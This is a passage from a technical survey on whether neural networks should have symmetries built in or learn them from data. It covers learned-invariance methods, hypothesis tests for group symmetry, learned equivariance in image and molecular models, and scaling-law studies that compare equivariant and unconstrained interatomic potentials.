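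LieGAN, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks for transformations that leave the distribution of the inputs unchanged, so it relies on the frequency assumption. The later LieAugmenter relies on the other assumption and looks for transformations that leave the answers correct. The difference matters when the data cover only part of each orbit. When the training digits were rotated between −90 and 90 degrees, LieGAN's estimate of the rotation generator became less accurate and varied between runs, while LieAugmenter's stayed close to the truth.

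The gain in accuracy was less clear. On test digits from the other half of the circle, a network without augmentation scored 55.2%, LieAugmenter 90.8%, and a network trained with LieGAN's transformations 91.6%. Hand-specified rotation reached 99.1%, although Santos-Escriche and colleagues describe LieAugmenter as matching it. LieAugmenter's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.5 points over three runs.

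The symmetry of molecules is harder to recover because it takes six generators, three for rotation and three for shifts. The table shows errors, in thousandths of an electronvolt, in predicting the energies of two electron orbitals in small molecules. All methods used the same network, with no symmetry built in.

| Augmentation | Highest occupied orbital | Lowest unoccupied orbital |
|---|---|---|
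| None | 52.7 | 43.5 |
| LieGAN | 43.5 | 36.4 |
| Augerino | 38.3 | 33.7 |
| LieAugmenter | 37.1 | 30.7 |
| Rotations and shifts, specified by hand | 36.5 | 29.8 |

LieAugmenter recovered most of the benefit of knowing the symmetry. But chemists already know this symmetry exactly, so the experiment tests the method but doesn't justify using it for molecules.

As a control, Santos-Escriche and colleagues also ran LieAugmenter on an artificial problem with no continuous symmetry. It still returned a generator with nearly all of its magnitude in one entry, but the dominant entry differed from run to run. They propose treating this inconsistency as a sign that there is no continuous symmetry to find. A researcher who ran the method only once might mistake the generator for a real symmetry. The method also can't find reflections, because a series of small transformations can't produce one.

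Karjol, Shubham and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms*, look for the symmetry in a function's frequencies and don't search over generators directly. Take a function of two angles, a and b, and write it as a sum of waves of the form exp(i(ma + nb)), where m and n are whole numbers. Now turn the first angle at rate p and the second at rate q. After a time t, each wave has been multiplied by exp(it(mp + nq)). The function stays the same at all times only if every wave in the sum satisfies

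mp + nq = 0

If both angles turn together, then p = q and only waves with n = −m survive, so the function depends only on the difference a − b. We can therefore infer the rates from which waves are missing. The method trains a network on such waves and penalizes it for using any that break the equation, while learning the rates and planes of rotation.

On a simulated double pendulum with 32,000 examples, the learned generator nearly matched the true one (a cosine similarity of 0.9999, against 0.92 for Augerino), and the prediction error was less than a third of Augerino's. On a particle physics task, recognizing the sprays of particles that top quarks produce, the method reached 84.9% accuracy against 74.9% for Augerino, and again recovered the rotation. But it covers only rotations with a single continuous parameter. The physical symmetries of the particle task also include changes of speed,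 which Karjol and colleagues left out of the search.

### What the designer still supplies

In all of these methods, people choose which kinds of symmetry are possible, and the details are learned from the data. Augerino and LILA can return only combinations of their six transformations, and AugNet only what is on its list. LieAugmenter comes closest to an open search, since its generators can be any matrices of a given size. But its experiment on two orbiting bodies restricted the search to transformations that act separately on each body's position and momentum. This fits the counting argument that a learner needs some initial preference, which here is for as much invariance as the data permit within the chosen family.

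Choosing a family of transformations requires some prior knowledge, but much less than knowing the symmetry. The designer of a digit reader can include rotation without knowing whether the safe limit is 15 degrees or 90. Ordinary training sometimes produces invariance even when no family is specified, but whether this makes methods that learn invariances within a chosen family unnecessary is a separate question.

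### A guarantee for unknown groups

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the right symmetry from limited data in a reasonable time. In September 2026, Soleymani and colleagues proved such a guarantee for regression, as a companion to their algorithm for known groups. The learner is given a finite group G, and the true symmetries form an unknown subgroup H of G. H must contain at least a fixed fraction κ of the elements of G (|H| ≥ κ|G|).

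The algorithm draws random members of G. For each one, it fits the regression twice, with and without the constraint that the function be invariant to that member, and compares the two fits on held-out data. It keeps the member if the constraint raises the error by no more than a small threshold. A random draw lands in H with probability at least κ, so about (log |G|)/κ draws contain enough members of H to generate all of it with high probability. Finally, the algorithm fits a function that is exactly invariant to everything it kept. If the space of functions has a fixed, finite dimension, the error shrinks as fast as it would if the learner had known H from the start.

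The condition on κ is restrictive. If G contains all orderings of ten items and H contains those that leave one particular item in place, H is a tenth of G and the search is easy. The search is much harder for the thermometers. If the manager doesn't know which thermometers share a room, G contains all 50! orderings of the fifty readings, while H contains the 120¹⁰ rearrangements within rooms. H is then about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of G, so random draws would practically never find a member of H other than the identity.

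The proof also assumes that the true function is drawn at random from the functions invariant to H, with no direction favoured. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because we can't distinguish a function that is almost invariant to a larger group from one that is exactly invariant to it. The result doesn't cover continuous groups, such as the group of all rotations. The algorithm also relies on held-out data, so it is closer to a very efficient search than to a method that learns an invariance from training loss alone.

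### Testing for a symmetry

Statisticians approach the same problem with hypothesis tests. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry*, give tests for symmetry under a single group that the researcher specifies in advance. The null hypothesis is that the symmetry holds.

Statistical tests can check the two assumptions about symmetry separately. A test of the frequency assumption applies random members of the group to the data and measures how far the transformed sample is from the original. Upright digits would fail this test for rotation. A test of the label assumption checks whether an input's position within its orbit gives any information about the label beyond what the orbit gives. Upright digits might pass this second test, since knowing the slant of a 7 doesn't help to identify it. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy suggest using such tests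 to check symmetries that a learning method has proposed.

Christie and Aston (2023), in *Estimating Maximal Symmetries of Regression Functions via Subgroup Lattices*, use tests to find the largest group under which a function is invariant. They can skip some tests because a function that isn't invariant to one group can't be invariant to any group that contains it, and a function that is invariant to two groups is invariant to everything they generate together.

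The four rotations and four reflections of a square contain ten groups, and six tests are enough to check a function's invariance under all of them. Take the function x² + 2y². Quarter turns and both diagonal reflections swap x² and y², which changes the function's value. With enough data, the tests will reject invariance under the quarter turns and each diagonal reflection, which also rules out the two larger groups that contain any of them. The five remaining groups are the identity alone, the half turn, the reflection across each axis, and the group generated by those two reflections.

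The groups that are not rejected form a confidence region. If the tests together have at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a true symmetry, the region contains the largest true group among the candidates with at least 95% probability. The researcher chooses the candidates, and Christie and Aston recommend starting with any symmetries already of interest. Their tests also require an assumption about how quickly the function can vary, which Chiu and Bloem-Reddy found too restrictive for their own experiments.

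The 95% protects only against rejecting a true symmetry. It does not limit how often a false one survives, and with too little data almost all false symmetries will. Christie and Aston take the largest surviving group as their estimate, so a very small dataset tends to produce an estimate with too much symmetry.

In the earlier example of face brightness, mirroring the images when there are only 100 photographs raises the expected squared error from 0.010 to 0.015. If the noise in the two halves of the face is independent, a standard test at the 5% level detects the difference of 0.2 between the halves only 29% of the time with that many photographs. A program that mirrors whenever the test finds no difference would mirror the other 71% of the time. With 500 photographs, the test detects the difference 89% of the time.

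## The case for leaving invariance to ordinary training at scale

Every method so far requires the designer to specify something about symmetry, even if only a family of transformations to search. The last option is to specify nothing and train an ordinary network on plenty of varied data. People who favour this rarely dispute that a built-in symmetry saves data, but they expect the saving to matter less every year, because data and computing power keep growing while the designer's knowledge stays the same.

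### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) defends that expectation with examples from the history of AI. If computing power were fixed, researchers could improve a program only by adding knowledge to it. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, computing power grows enormously, and methods that can use the increase perform best. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while many researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models overtook programs that contained knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In Sutton's account, built-in knowledge always helps at first, but progress then levels off and a more general method does better.

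Sutton lists symmetries, along with space and objects, among the things designers should not build in. His argument is stronger for some symmetries than for others. The chess and speech researchers built in their own incomplete ideas of how people solve a problem. The belief that a rotated photograph keeps its label is similar, since it is roughly true, with many exceptions. But the energy of an isolated molecule doesn't depend on its orientation, so there are no exceptions to learn from data. Designers who leave this symmetry out need a different reason, usually speed.

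### Faster layers and room for exceptions

Graphics processors are very good at multiplying large dense matrices, which is most of what a transformer does. Chaitjo's blog post *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?* calls this advantage a hardware lottery. For the same amount of computation, a transformer can run many more training iterations than an equivariant network, and this may outweigh what the equivariant network gains from its symmetry.

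Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, timed a transformer with a billion weights against an equivariant network with six million. On a system of 100 atoms, the transformer took 17 milliseconds and the equivariant network took 26. Equivariant networks like this one use each weight several times per prediction and perform many sparse operations, which current hardware often handles slowly.

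Leaving invariance to training also means there is less to build. Eissler, Korjakow and colleagues (2026) point out in *How simple can you go?* that an equivariant network can use only equivariant operations, which makes it hard for its designers to adopt improvements from the rest of machine learning.

For tasks with approximate symmetries, the main attraction of ordinary training is flexibility. Augerino learns one range of rotations for all ten digits, but an ordinary network can learn to ignore every rotation of a 0 and only small rotations of a 6. The network that Mahan and colleagues trained learned roughly this from the angles of the training digits, with no change to its architecture.

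### What image classifiers pick up

The early evidence that ordinary training produces invariance came from image classifiers. In 2021, Bouchacourt and colleagues traced most of a classifier's invariance to its training photographs, and they found a similar pattern in convolutional residual networks and in vision transformers, which have no convolutional layers. A year later, in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues surveyed hundreds of pretrained image models, measuring how far each model's output departs from the equivariant answer when the image moves by a tiny amount. Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture, and a trained transformer could be more equivariant than a convolutional network.

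These results are several years old, and a survey of finished models can't identify a cause, because size, accuracy, quantity of data and strength of augmentation usually rise together. Most image classifiers of that period also trained on random crops, which shift the picture, so their designers had already built some knowledge of shifts into the training.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, object to the measure. It needs a rule for how each hidden layer should respond when the image turns, and Gruver and colleagues assumed that image-like features turn with the image. This assumption fails for a basic edge detector that subtracts the brightness to the left of each pixel from the brightness to the right. A half turn swaps left and right, so every value changes sign as well as position. This change is completely predictable, but a measure based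 on the assumption that values only move will report a large error.

Schlesinger and colleagues instead check whether a layer's outputs for the original and the rotated images determine each other, without specifying how. They ran the edge filter on all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels. It scored 1 for half turns, under which it is equivariant, and 0.195 for quarter turns, under which it isn't. Real networks have too many possible outputs for this calculation, so for those they compare the pattern of similarities between images before and after the rotation. A score below 1 on this second test rules out exact equivariance under certain assumptions, but a score of 1 doesn't prove it. Augmentation usually raised the score across architectures and tasks.

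The objection mainly affects findings about hidden layers. A classifier's final output should stay the same when the input is transformed, so the trend with model size probably still holds there.

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, tracked invariance in a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, over 200 passes through CIFAR-100. The network's response to small rotations, shifts and changes of size settled within the first ten passes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the deepest layer's invariance was about 0.28 after training on unaltered images and 0.41 after training with these changes added, so augmentation added substantially to the invariance that ordinary training produced. Bouchacourt and colleagues had found a smaller contribution from augmentation, possibly because Lin and colleagues tested on the same kinds of change that they had trained on. CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training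 images, all tiny, so the experiment is weak evidence about very large models.

### Images without hand-made augmentations

Self-supervised training, which uses unlabeled images, seems hard to do without augmentation. In the most common approach, the network receives two altered views of one photograph and learns to give them similar outputs, so the alterations define what it should ignore. Reducing the alterations to random crops and zooms lowered ImageNet accuracy by 27.6 points for SimCLR and 13.1 points for BYOL, two well-known methods.

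Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, repeated the experiment with a newer method, DINOv2, and up to 140 million images. They compared four ways of making the views. The first, the original recipe, crops and zooms at random, then recolours, blurs or mirrors each view separately. The second applies the same changes to all the views of a photograph, so the network still trains on more varied pictures but no longer learns to ignore the changes. The third only crops and zooms, and the fourth only crops. All four also hide random patches of the image. The table shows the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on the outputs of the networks that were trained on the largest dataset.

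| How the views differ | ImageNet | Species of plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Crops, zooms and separate colour changes | 84.4% | 73.6% |
| Crops, zooms and shared colour changes | 84.0% | 73.6% |
| Crops and zooms | 83.5% | 71.1% |
| Crops only | 83.4% | 71.4% |

The difference on ImageNet between the first two versions shrank from 1.3 points with about a million training images to 0.4 with 140 million. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mainly by making the dataset larger and more varied, and that the invariance it teaches is secondary.

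But the networks did not learn the missing invariances on their own. Moutakanni and colleagues measured the similarity between a network's outputs for 16 altered copies of the same image. It was 0.69 with the original recipe and 0.56 with crops only. The network trained with crops only was less invariant but recognized images almost as well. This is evidence that recognition at this scale doesn't need much invariance to changes such as colour, not that scale produces that invariance.

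The extra invariance hurt performance on some images. On traffic signs, the network trained with crops alone reached 85.1%, compared with 80.3% for the original recipe. Adding random zooms to the crops lowered the result to 76.3%. On company logos, crops alone did worse than the original recipe, with 76.9% compared with 80.1%.

Scaling up the network had the opposite effect from scaling up the data. The advantage of the original recipe over the best version without colour changes grew from 0.6 points for the two smallest networks to 1.5 for the largest, consistent with RandAugment's finding that larger networks need stronger augmentation. The effect of augmentation also depended on the training settings. With settings tuned for long runs on large datasets, cutting the augmentations down to crops and zooms lowered DINOv2's score by 29.1 points on ImageNet's million images. Settings chosen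 for a small run removed most of that loss.

Crops are still a choice made by people. One crop may show a dog's head and another its back legs, and training pushes the network to give both a similar output. Moutakanni and colleagues defend crops and hidden patches as nearly universal because they only remove part of the input, which can also be done with sounds, graphs or medical scans. Other self-supervised methods, such as MAE, train the network to fill in the hidden patches instead of comparing views. These methods never relied on colour changes, but they scored lower on the same kind of test (78.0% on ImageNet for MAE), though with a smaller training set.

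### Proteins and molecules

AlphaFold is the best-known scientific model to give up a built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 2 assembled a protein with an equivariant module that gave each amino acid its own reference frame. AlphaFold 3 replaced that module with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise in repeated steps (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). *How the technologies behind self-driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL-E2 are changing structural biology* (2024) describes the new module as dropping nearly everything that people had credited for AlphaFold 2's success.

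The new module works on raw coordinates. According to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* (2026), this means it doesn't need reference frames that only make sense for amino acids, so it can also handle DNA, ions and drug molecules. Eissler and colleagues report that the AlphaFold team made the change because of engineering complexity. The type of model, its scope and its treatment of symmetry changed together, so AlphaFold 3's success doesn't show how much the team gained by dropping equivariance. The team also trained the model on randomly transformed copies of the training data, so people still specified the symmetry.

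Unconstrained networks have also done well at generating the three-dimensional shapes of small molecules. The blogger chaitjo argues that exact symmetry matters less here because the noisy intermediate steps of a diffusion model don't represent real molecules. The model also doesn't have to produce a particular orientation, since a correct molecule is correct in any orientation.

Molecular dynamics is more demanding. A simulation program computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance and repeats this many times. Researchers train networks to replace the slow quantum calculation of the forces, and a force that changes strength when the molecule turns is physically wrong. Eissler and colleagues changed an existing transformer as little as they could and trained it on about 30 million structures, using two randomly rotated and mirrored copies of each. The transformer's average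 force error was 29.9 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), against 42.5 for PaiNN, an equivariant network. In simulations of four small molecules it ran about 18 times as fast as NequIP, another equivariant network, but its force error was 2.6 against NequIP's 1.6. On larger structures the simulated energy diverged.

Kreiman and colleagues went further and gave their billion-weight transformer only a list of atoms and their coordinates. They compared it with eSEN, the six-million-weight equivariant network, after similar total training computation on the same four million structures. Both networks predicted energies and forces for molecules whose compositions were not in the training data.

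| | eSEN, equivariant | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Energy error (thousandths of an electronvolt) | 129.8 | 118.0 |
| Force error (the same, per ångström) | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| Time for 100 atoms | 26.3 ms | 17.2 ms |

The transformer was 9% better on energies and 41% worse on forces, which matter more in simulations. Its predicted forces rotated almost exactly with the molecule, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99, but Kreiman and colleagues had trained it on rotated copies. Its use of distance is better evidence of discovery, because they gave it no such hint about distance. Most molecular networks have a hand-set limit on how far apart two atoms can be and still interact, often somewhere between 6 and 12 ångströms. In the transformer's early layers, the attention between atoms fell off steeply over the same range, and in its later layers attention reached further when an atom was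 isolated.

*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results for this approach. Its network, PET, uses transformers to process each atom's neighbourhood and does not enforce rotation symmetry. On a benchmark of seven groups of molecules, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven and lower force errors in five. It needed three times as many passes through the data as eSEN, but Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total computation was about the same because each pass took less computation. On a second benchmark, for discovering materials, they averaged PET's predictions over a grid of rotations, which restored much of the symmetry by hand.

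PET learns the symmetry in stages rather than gradually. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, tracked a version of PET through 2,000 passes over the data. For about the first 20 passes, the predicted forces behaved mostly like numbers with no direction, then abruptly began to behave like arrows that turn with the structure. Part of the predicted stress on a crystal, which responds to rotation in a more complicated way, began to behave correctly only after about 200 passes. The finished network was still not exactly symmetric, and the typical error from this asymmetry was 10% of the total error for energies and 31% for forces.

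### Counting the copies

Bigi and colleagues also offer a way to decide which symmetries a designer can leave to training. They estimate how many transformed copies of a structure are needed to cover all its variants finely enough, assuming the energy can change substantially when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström.

Inversion, which reflects every atom through a central point, needs one extra copy. For rotations, the estimate uses the most distant atom that still matters, about 4 ångströms from the centre. Rotations can carry it to any point on a sphere with an area of 4π × 4² ≈ 200 square ångströms, and dividing that area into patches of 0.1 by 0.1 ångströms gives about 20,000 copies. Shifts in open space need infinitely many copies, but in a crystal that repeats every 10 ångströms in each direction, there are (10/0.1)³, or one million, positions to cover. For permutations, the 30 neighbours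 of an atom can be ordered in 30! ways.

| Symmetry | Copies needed per structure |
|---|---|
| Inversion | 2, including the original |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shift within a repeating cell | about 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbours | about 3 × 10³² |

They consider 20,000 attainable, especially since a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in different orientations. The figure is rough and arguably too low, because it includes only where one atom ends up and leaves out rotations about the line through that atom. Including those rotations at the same resolution would multiply the figure by about 250, to five million.

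Random copies also cover the variants inefficiently. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) notes that the remaining asymmetry falls as one over the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. A model without the symmetry may also have more to learn. In an example with a linear model, one group of terms needs 5⁴ = 625 coefficients without rotation symmetry and five with it.

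In practice, training needs far fewer copies than the count suggests. Kreiman and colleagues trained the transformer for 10 passes and then 60 more, which amounts to about 70 orientations of each structure if every pass used a new one. What it learned about rotating one molecule evidently carried over to others. The count is based on learning every variant separately, so it overstates how many copies a network needs if it generalizes between them.

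How well a network generalizes depends on the symmetry and the architecture. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes, varying the number of transformed copies in the training data. It learned to ignore shifts and changes of size from few copies. It needed more for rotations, and combinations of shifts and rotations were harder than either alone. Shears and uneven stretches needed many more copies, and accuracy on them was still lower.

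They attribute the result for rotations to how attention works. A transformer compares two points x and y through a score xᵀBy, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the vectors' lengths and the angle between them, which rotation doesn't change. The network can therefore become invariant by learning one simple matrix, without learning each orientation separately. After the network was trained on 16 rotated copies of each shape, its attention scores for new shapes hardly changed when the shapes were rotated. Learning such a matrix doesn't work for shears, which change lengths and angles.

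The finding that shifts are easy to learn and Bigi and colleagues' claim that they are impossible to learn concern different tasks. A network can still classify a chair correctly if its output varies slightly as the chair moves, but a predicted energy has to be right to a fine tolerance at every position. Bigi and colleagues also expect the learned symmetry to fail at positions outside the training range, which is a separate problem from the number of copies.

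Kreiman and colleagues found that a transformer can learn to be nearly invariant to permutations of atoms. A transformer normally treats its inputs as an unordered set, so they added labels that gave the atoms an arbitrary order and tested whether the trained network's predictions depended on it. Shuffling the atoms changed the predicted energy by less than 0.005 electronvolts on average, under 5% of the model's error. The network learned this from far fewer examples than the 30! possible orderings of 30 atoms, probably because it still processed every atom with the same weights and only had to learn to disregard the labels.

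Even so, they left the labels out of their main model, and in its final stage of training it was exactly equivariant to reordering the atoms. They recommend that others build in this symmetry too, since it is so easy. According to Bigi and colleagues, nearly all current graph networks for atomic energies and forces enforce permutation and shift symmetry. Several recent ones leave rotation to training, and some others build in rotation but not inversion, which can be taught by adding just one inverted copy of each training structure.

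## Does a known symmetry still help when data and compute are plentiful?

Some unconstrained networks match equivariant ones on molecular benchmarks and others fall behind, but a comparison at a single size can't show which kind will gain more from a larger budget. To find out, researchers train both kinds at many sizes and compare how fast their errors fall.

### A constant factor or a steeper curve

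In many areas of machine learning, the error of a well-tuned network falls roughly as a power of the computation that goes into training it:

error = F / C^γ

C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs), F is a constant, and γ is the scaling exponent. Suppose two networks both have an exponent of 0.25, and the one with the built-in symmetry has half the error of the other at a given compute budget. It then has half the error at every budget, and the unconstrained network needs 2⁴ = 16 times as much computation to match it. This factor is large but doesn't grow with the budget, and the unconstrained network can make up part of it if its layers run faster. The absolute difference between the errors also shrinks as both approach zero, until it is too small to matter for the task.

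Now suppose the exponents are 0.15 without the symmetry and 0.40 with it. Each tenfold increase in computation then multiplies the ratio between the two errors by 10^0.25 ≈ 1.8, so three such increases turn a twofold gap into an elevenfold one. In that case, having more computation is a reason to build the symmetry in.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) describes a common expectation that built-in symmetry changes only the constant factor. Theory and experiments on language and images suggest that choosing between two sufficiently flexible architectures changes this factor, F, but not the exponent, γ. The sample-complexity theorems are less clear-cut, since under them a continuous symmetry can raise the exponent.

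### Colliding objects

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) measured the curves on a simulated physics problem in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. The network receives the direction of gravity and the position of every corner on the objects' surfaces at two moments, and predicts the corners' positions at the next. Shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole scene leaves the physics unchanged, as long as the direction of gravity turns with it.

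They compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has a similar structure but builds in these symmetries. Both networks ignore the order in which they receive the pieces of surface, and both move each object as a rigid whole, so the comparison isolates the geometric symmetries fairly well. For each compute budget from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOPs, they tried several splits between network size and training length.

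The exponents were 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one. Their 95% confidence intervals (0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267) overlap almost entirely, so the experiment gives no evidence that the symmetry makes the curve steeper. The equivariant network's error was about half as large throughout. On the fitted curves, the standard transformer would need about 21 times as much computation to match it at the smallest budget and about nine times as much at the largest.

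These figures count theoretical operations. Brehmer and colleagues warn that two networks with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in actual training time. The equivariant network was the slower one, as such networks often are on current hardware. Much of its advantage could therefore disappear when training is measured in hours, at least until there is a faster implementation.

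In a second experiment they fixed the budget at 10^18 FLOPs and varied the amount of distinct training data by a factor of 100,000. With little data, the standard transformer fell far behind. Training it on randomly transformed copies closed this gap if it went through the data thousands of times. With so much data that each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network kept its lead. Augmentation made up for a shortage of data, but it didn't reduce the computation the standard transformer needed.

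The experiment covers one task, and its largest compute budget is about a millionth of that used for the largest language models. Brehmer and colleagues make no claim about larger budgets.

### Thirty-four million molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh got a different result a year later. They trained interatomic potentials, networks that predict energies and forces for atoms, on 34 million electrically neutral molecules from the Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) dataset. They trained each network on every molecule once.

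All four architectures pass messages between neighbouring atoms. The unconstrained one works directly on the displacement between two atoms, so shifting the molecule doesn't affect it but rotating the molecule does. EGNN gives each atom a set of vectors that rotate with the molecule. GemNet-OC uses only distances and angles. eSEN adds higher-order features, which record finer directional patterns than a vector can. For example, if an atom's four neighbours sit at the corners of a square or a regular tetrahedron centred on it, the vectors pointing to them sum to zero in both cases, but higher-order features can tell the two arrangements apart.

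| Network | Rotation symmetry | Largest version (weights) | Exponent | Fall in error from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 79 million | 0.142 | 28% | 132 times |
| EGNN | built in, arrows | 63 million | 0.173 | 33% | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | built in, distances and angles | 8.3 million | 0.255 | 44% | 15 times |
| eSEN | built in, higher-order features | 3.7 million | 0.403 | 60% | 5.6 times |

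On the fitted curves, the unconstrained network's error is 2.4 times that of eSEN at 10^16 FLOPs and 4.4 times at 10^17. The gap also widened with training time on identical processors, which answers the main worry about the rigid-body study. It persisted on a more varied set of four million structures that included metal complexes and fragments of biological molecules.

They then tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry by adding five randomly rotated copies of every molecule to the loss. This made the network slightly more data-efficient but left the compute exponent unchanged. Because the network processed six molecules instead of one, its error at a given compute budget was about 1.3 times as high. When they trained on only 1% of the molecules for 100 passes, the unconstrained network overfitted unless it received rotated copies. With them, its exponent returned to 0.14,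 as if the copies were new molecules. The gap between it and eSEN kept growing in this setting too.

Averaging the trained network's predictions over 32 rotations helped very little and didn't change how error fell with the number of weights. The unconstrained network had therefore largely learned to respect rotation, but it still predicted energies and forces less accurately than eSEN. eSEN's advantage came from what it learned internally, which symmetrizing the other network's output couldn't supply. Mei and colleagues found something similar for kernel methods.

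The size of the effect is hard to explain. The molecules have 27 atoms on average, and so 81 coordinates, of which rotation accounts for only three. In one theory, the scaling exponent is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, so removing three of the 81 would raise it by about 4%. But the exponent of eSEN is nearly three times that of the unconstrained network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry does more than reduce the dimension, and leave the explanation to future theory.

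### What else differs between the networks

Another explanation is that the four networks differ in more than symmetry. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN are all exactly symmetric under rotation, yet their exponents run from 0.17 to 0.40. Going from no symmetry to exact symmetry with arrows raises the exponent by only 0.03. Increasing the highest order of the features in eSEN from 2 to 4 also raised its exponent, although both versions have the same symmetry. Much of what the study calls a higher degree of equivariance is therefore a richer description of the geometry. Equivariant layers may make such a description practical, because they supply the rules for combining higher-order features. But a designer who builds in rotation symmetry with arrows alone should expect an exponent closer to 0.17 than to 0.40.

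The networks also differ in depth. The unconstrained one has five layers, because adding more made it worse, while EGNN and eSEN have 12. GemNet-OC includes neighbours up to 10 ångströms away, and the others only up to 6. For most of the networks, the team chose the depth and learning rate at a size of about a million weights, then made larger versions only by increasing the width.

Every model also had to fit on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, so the eSEN curve rests on seven models with between 0.4 and 3.7 million weights. *Are neural scaling laws leading quantum chemistry astray?* (2025) lists the sizes of several published potentials trained on OMol25. One version of Orb v3, which is unconstrained, has 25 million weights, and UMA-M-1.1, an equivariant model built on eSEN, has 1.4 billion. A slope measured on models with a few million weights may not hold for networks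 that large.

The exponents of the two studies are also not directly comparable, because Brehmer and colleagues used squared error and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not. Converting squared error to the typical size of an error halves the rigid-body exponents, to about 0.13 for the standard transformer and 0.12 for the equivariant one. The standard transformer's exponent is then close to that of the unconstrained molecular network (0.14), while the symmetric networks behave differently in the two studies.

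Both teams also fitted a more detailed formula, in which one part of the error falls with the number of weights N and another with the amount of training D, measured in surface pieces or atoms:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

The compute exponent follows from the other two, as γ = αβ/(α + β).

| Study and network | α (weights) | β (training) |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies, standard transformer | 0.91 | 0.38 |
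| Rigid bodies, equivariant transformer | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Molecules, unconstrained | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Molecules, eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 |

In both studies, the exponent for training is roughly twice as large with the symmetry built in, but the effect of adding weights differs. In the rigid-body study, the equivariant network gained much less from extra weights than the standard one did, which cancelled its advantage in training. In the molecular study, it gained much more, so the two advantages added up.

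The practical advice therefore conflicts. With ten times the compute, the rigid-body fits suggest making the equivariant network about five times larger and training it twice as long, with roughly the reverse split for the standard transformer. The molecular fits suggest increasing model size and training length by about a factor of three each for every architecture.

Brehmer and colleagues suggest a reason specific to their task. Objects in free fall follow simple rules that the Geometric Algebra Transformer can express with very few weights, so even a small version does well. Predicting collisions takes many more weights, and the symmetry may help less there. If they are right, the exponents depend on how well an architecture suits a task, and neither study measures an effect of symmetry that would carry over to other problems.

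### A penalty on internal features

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested only one symmetry penalty in the loss, which compares the network's final predictions for rotated molecules with the correctly rotated answers. They acknowledge that another penalty might scale differently. In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) applied a symmetry penalty to the internal features of an ordinary transformer.

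The TransIP method trains a small second network alongside the transformer. This network takes a rotation and the transformer's features for a molecule, and predicts the features the transformer will produce for the rotated molecule. Training penalizes the squared difference between the predicted and actual features, which lets the features change when the molecule turns but encourages them to change predictably. After training, a single fixed transformation of the features accounted for most of the effect of a given rotation on 100 different molecules.

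The table compares TransIP with the same transformer trained on rotated copies, using five passes through OMol25 data. It shows the average force error in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström.

| Weights | Training molecules | Rotated copies | TransIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1 million | 600 | 255 |
| 14 million | 4 million | 180 | 147 |
| 85 million | 4 million | 368 | 74 |
| 302 million | 4 million | 485 | 58 |

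Elhag and colleagues conclude that TransIP scales better than augmentation with rotated copies. Their results support this for larger networks but not for more data. Going from one million to four million molecules cut the force error by 70% with augmentation and by 43% with TransIP, and the energy errors were then almost equal (23.5 and 22.3 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom).

The comparison across network sizes has a different problem. The augmented transformer got worse as it grew, whereas larger networks normally do at least as well if the training settings suit them. The billion-weight transformer of Kreiman and colleagues, which also trained on rotated copies of OMol25 molecules, had a force error of 18.4, though after far more passes through the data. The larger augmented transformers in the TransIP study were therefore probably undertrained or poorly tuned. TransIP also has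 to process each molecule in two orientations to compute its penalty, so an equal number of passes doesn't mean equal computation. Elhag and colleagues fitted no scaling exponent, and their longer runs of 80 passes, which also gave the network information about distances between atoms, have no augmented transformer to compare with.

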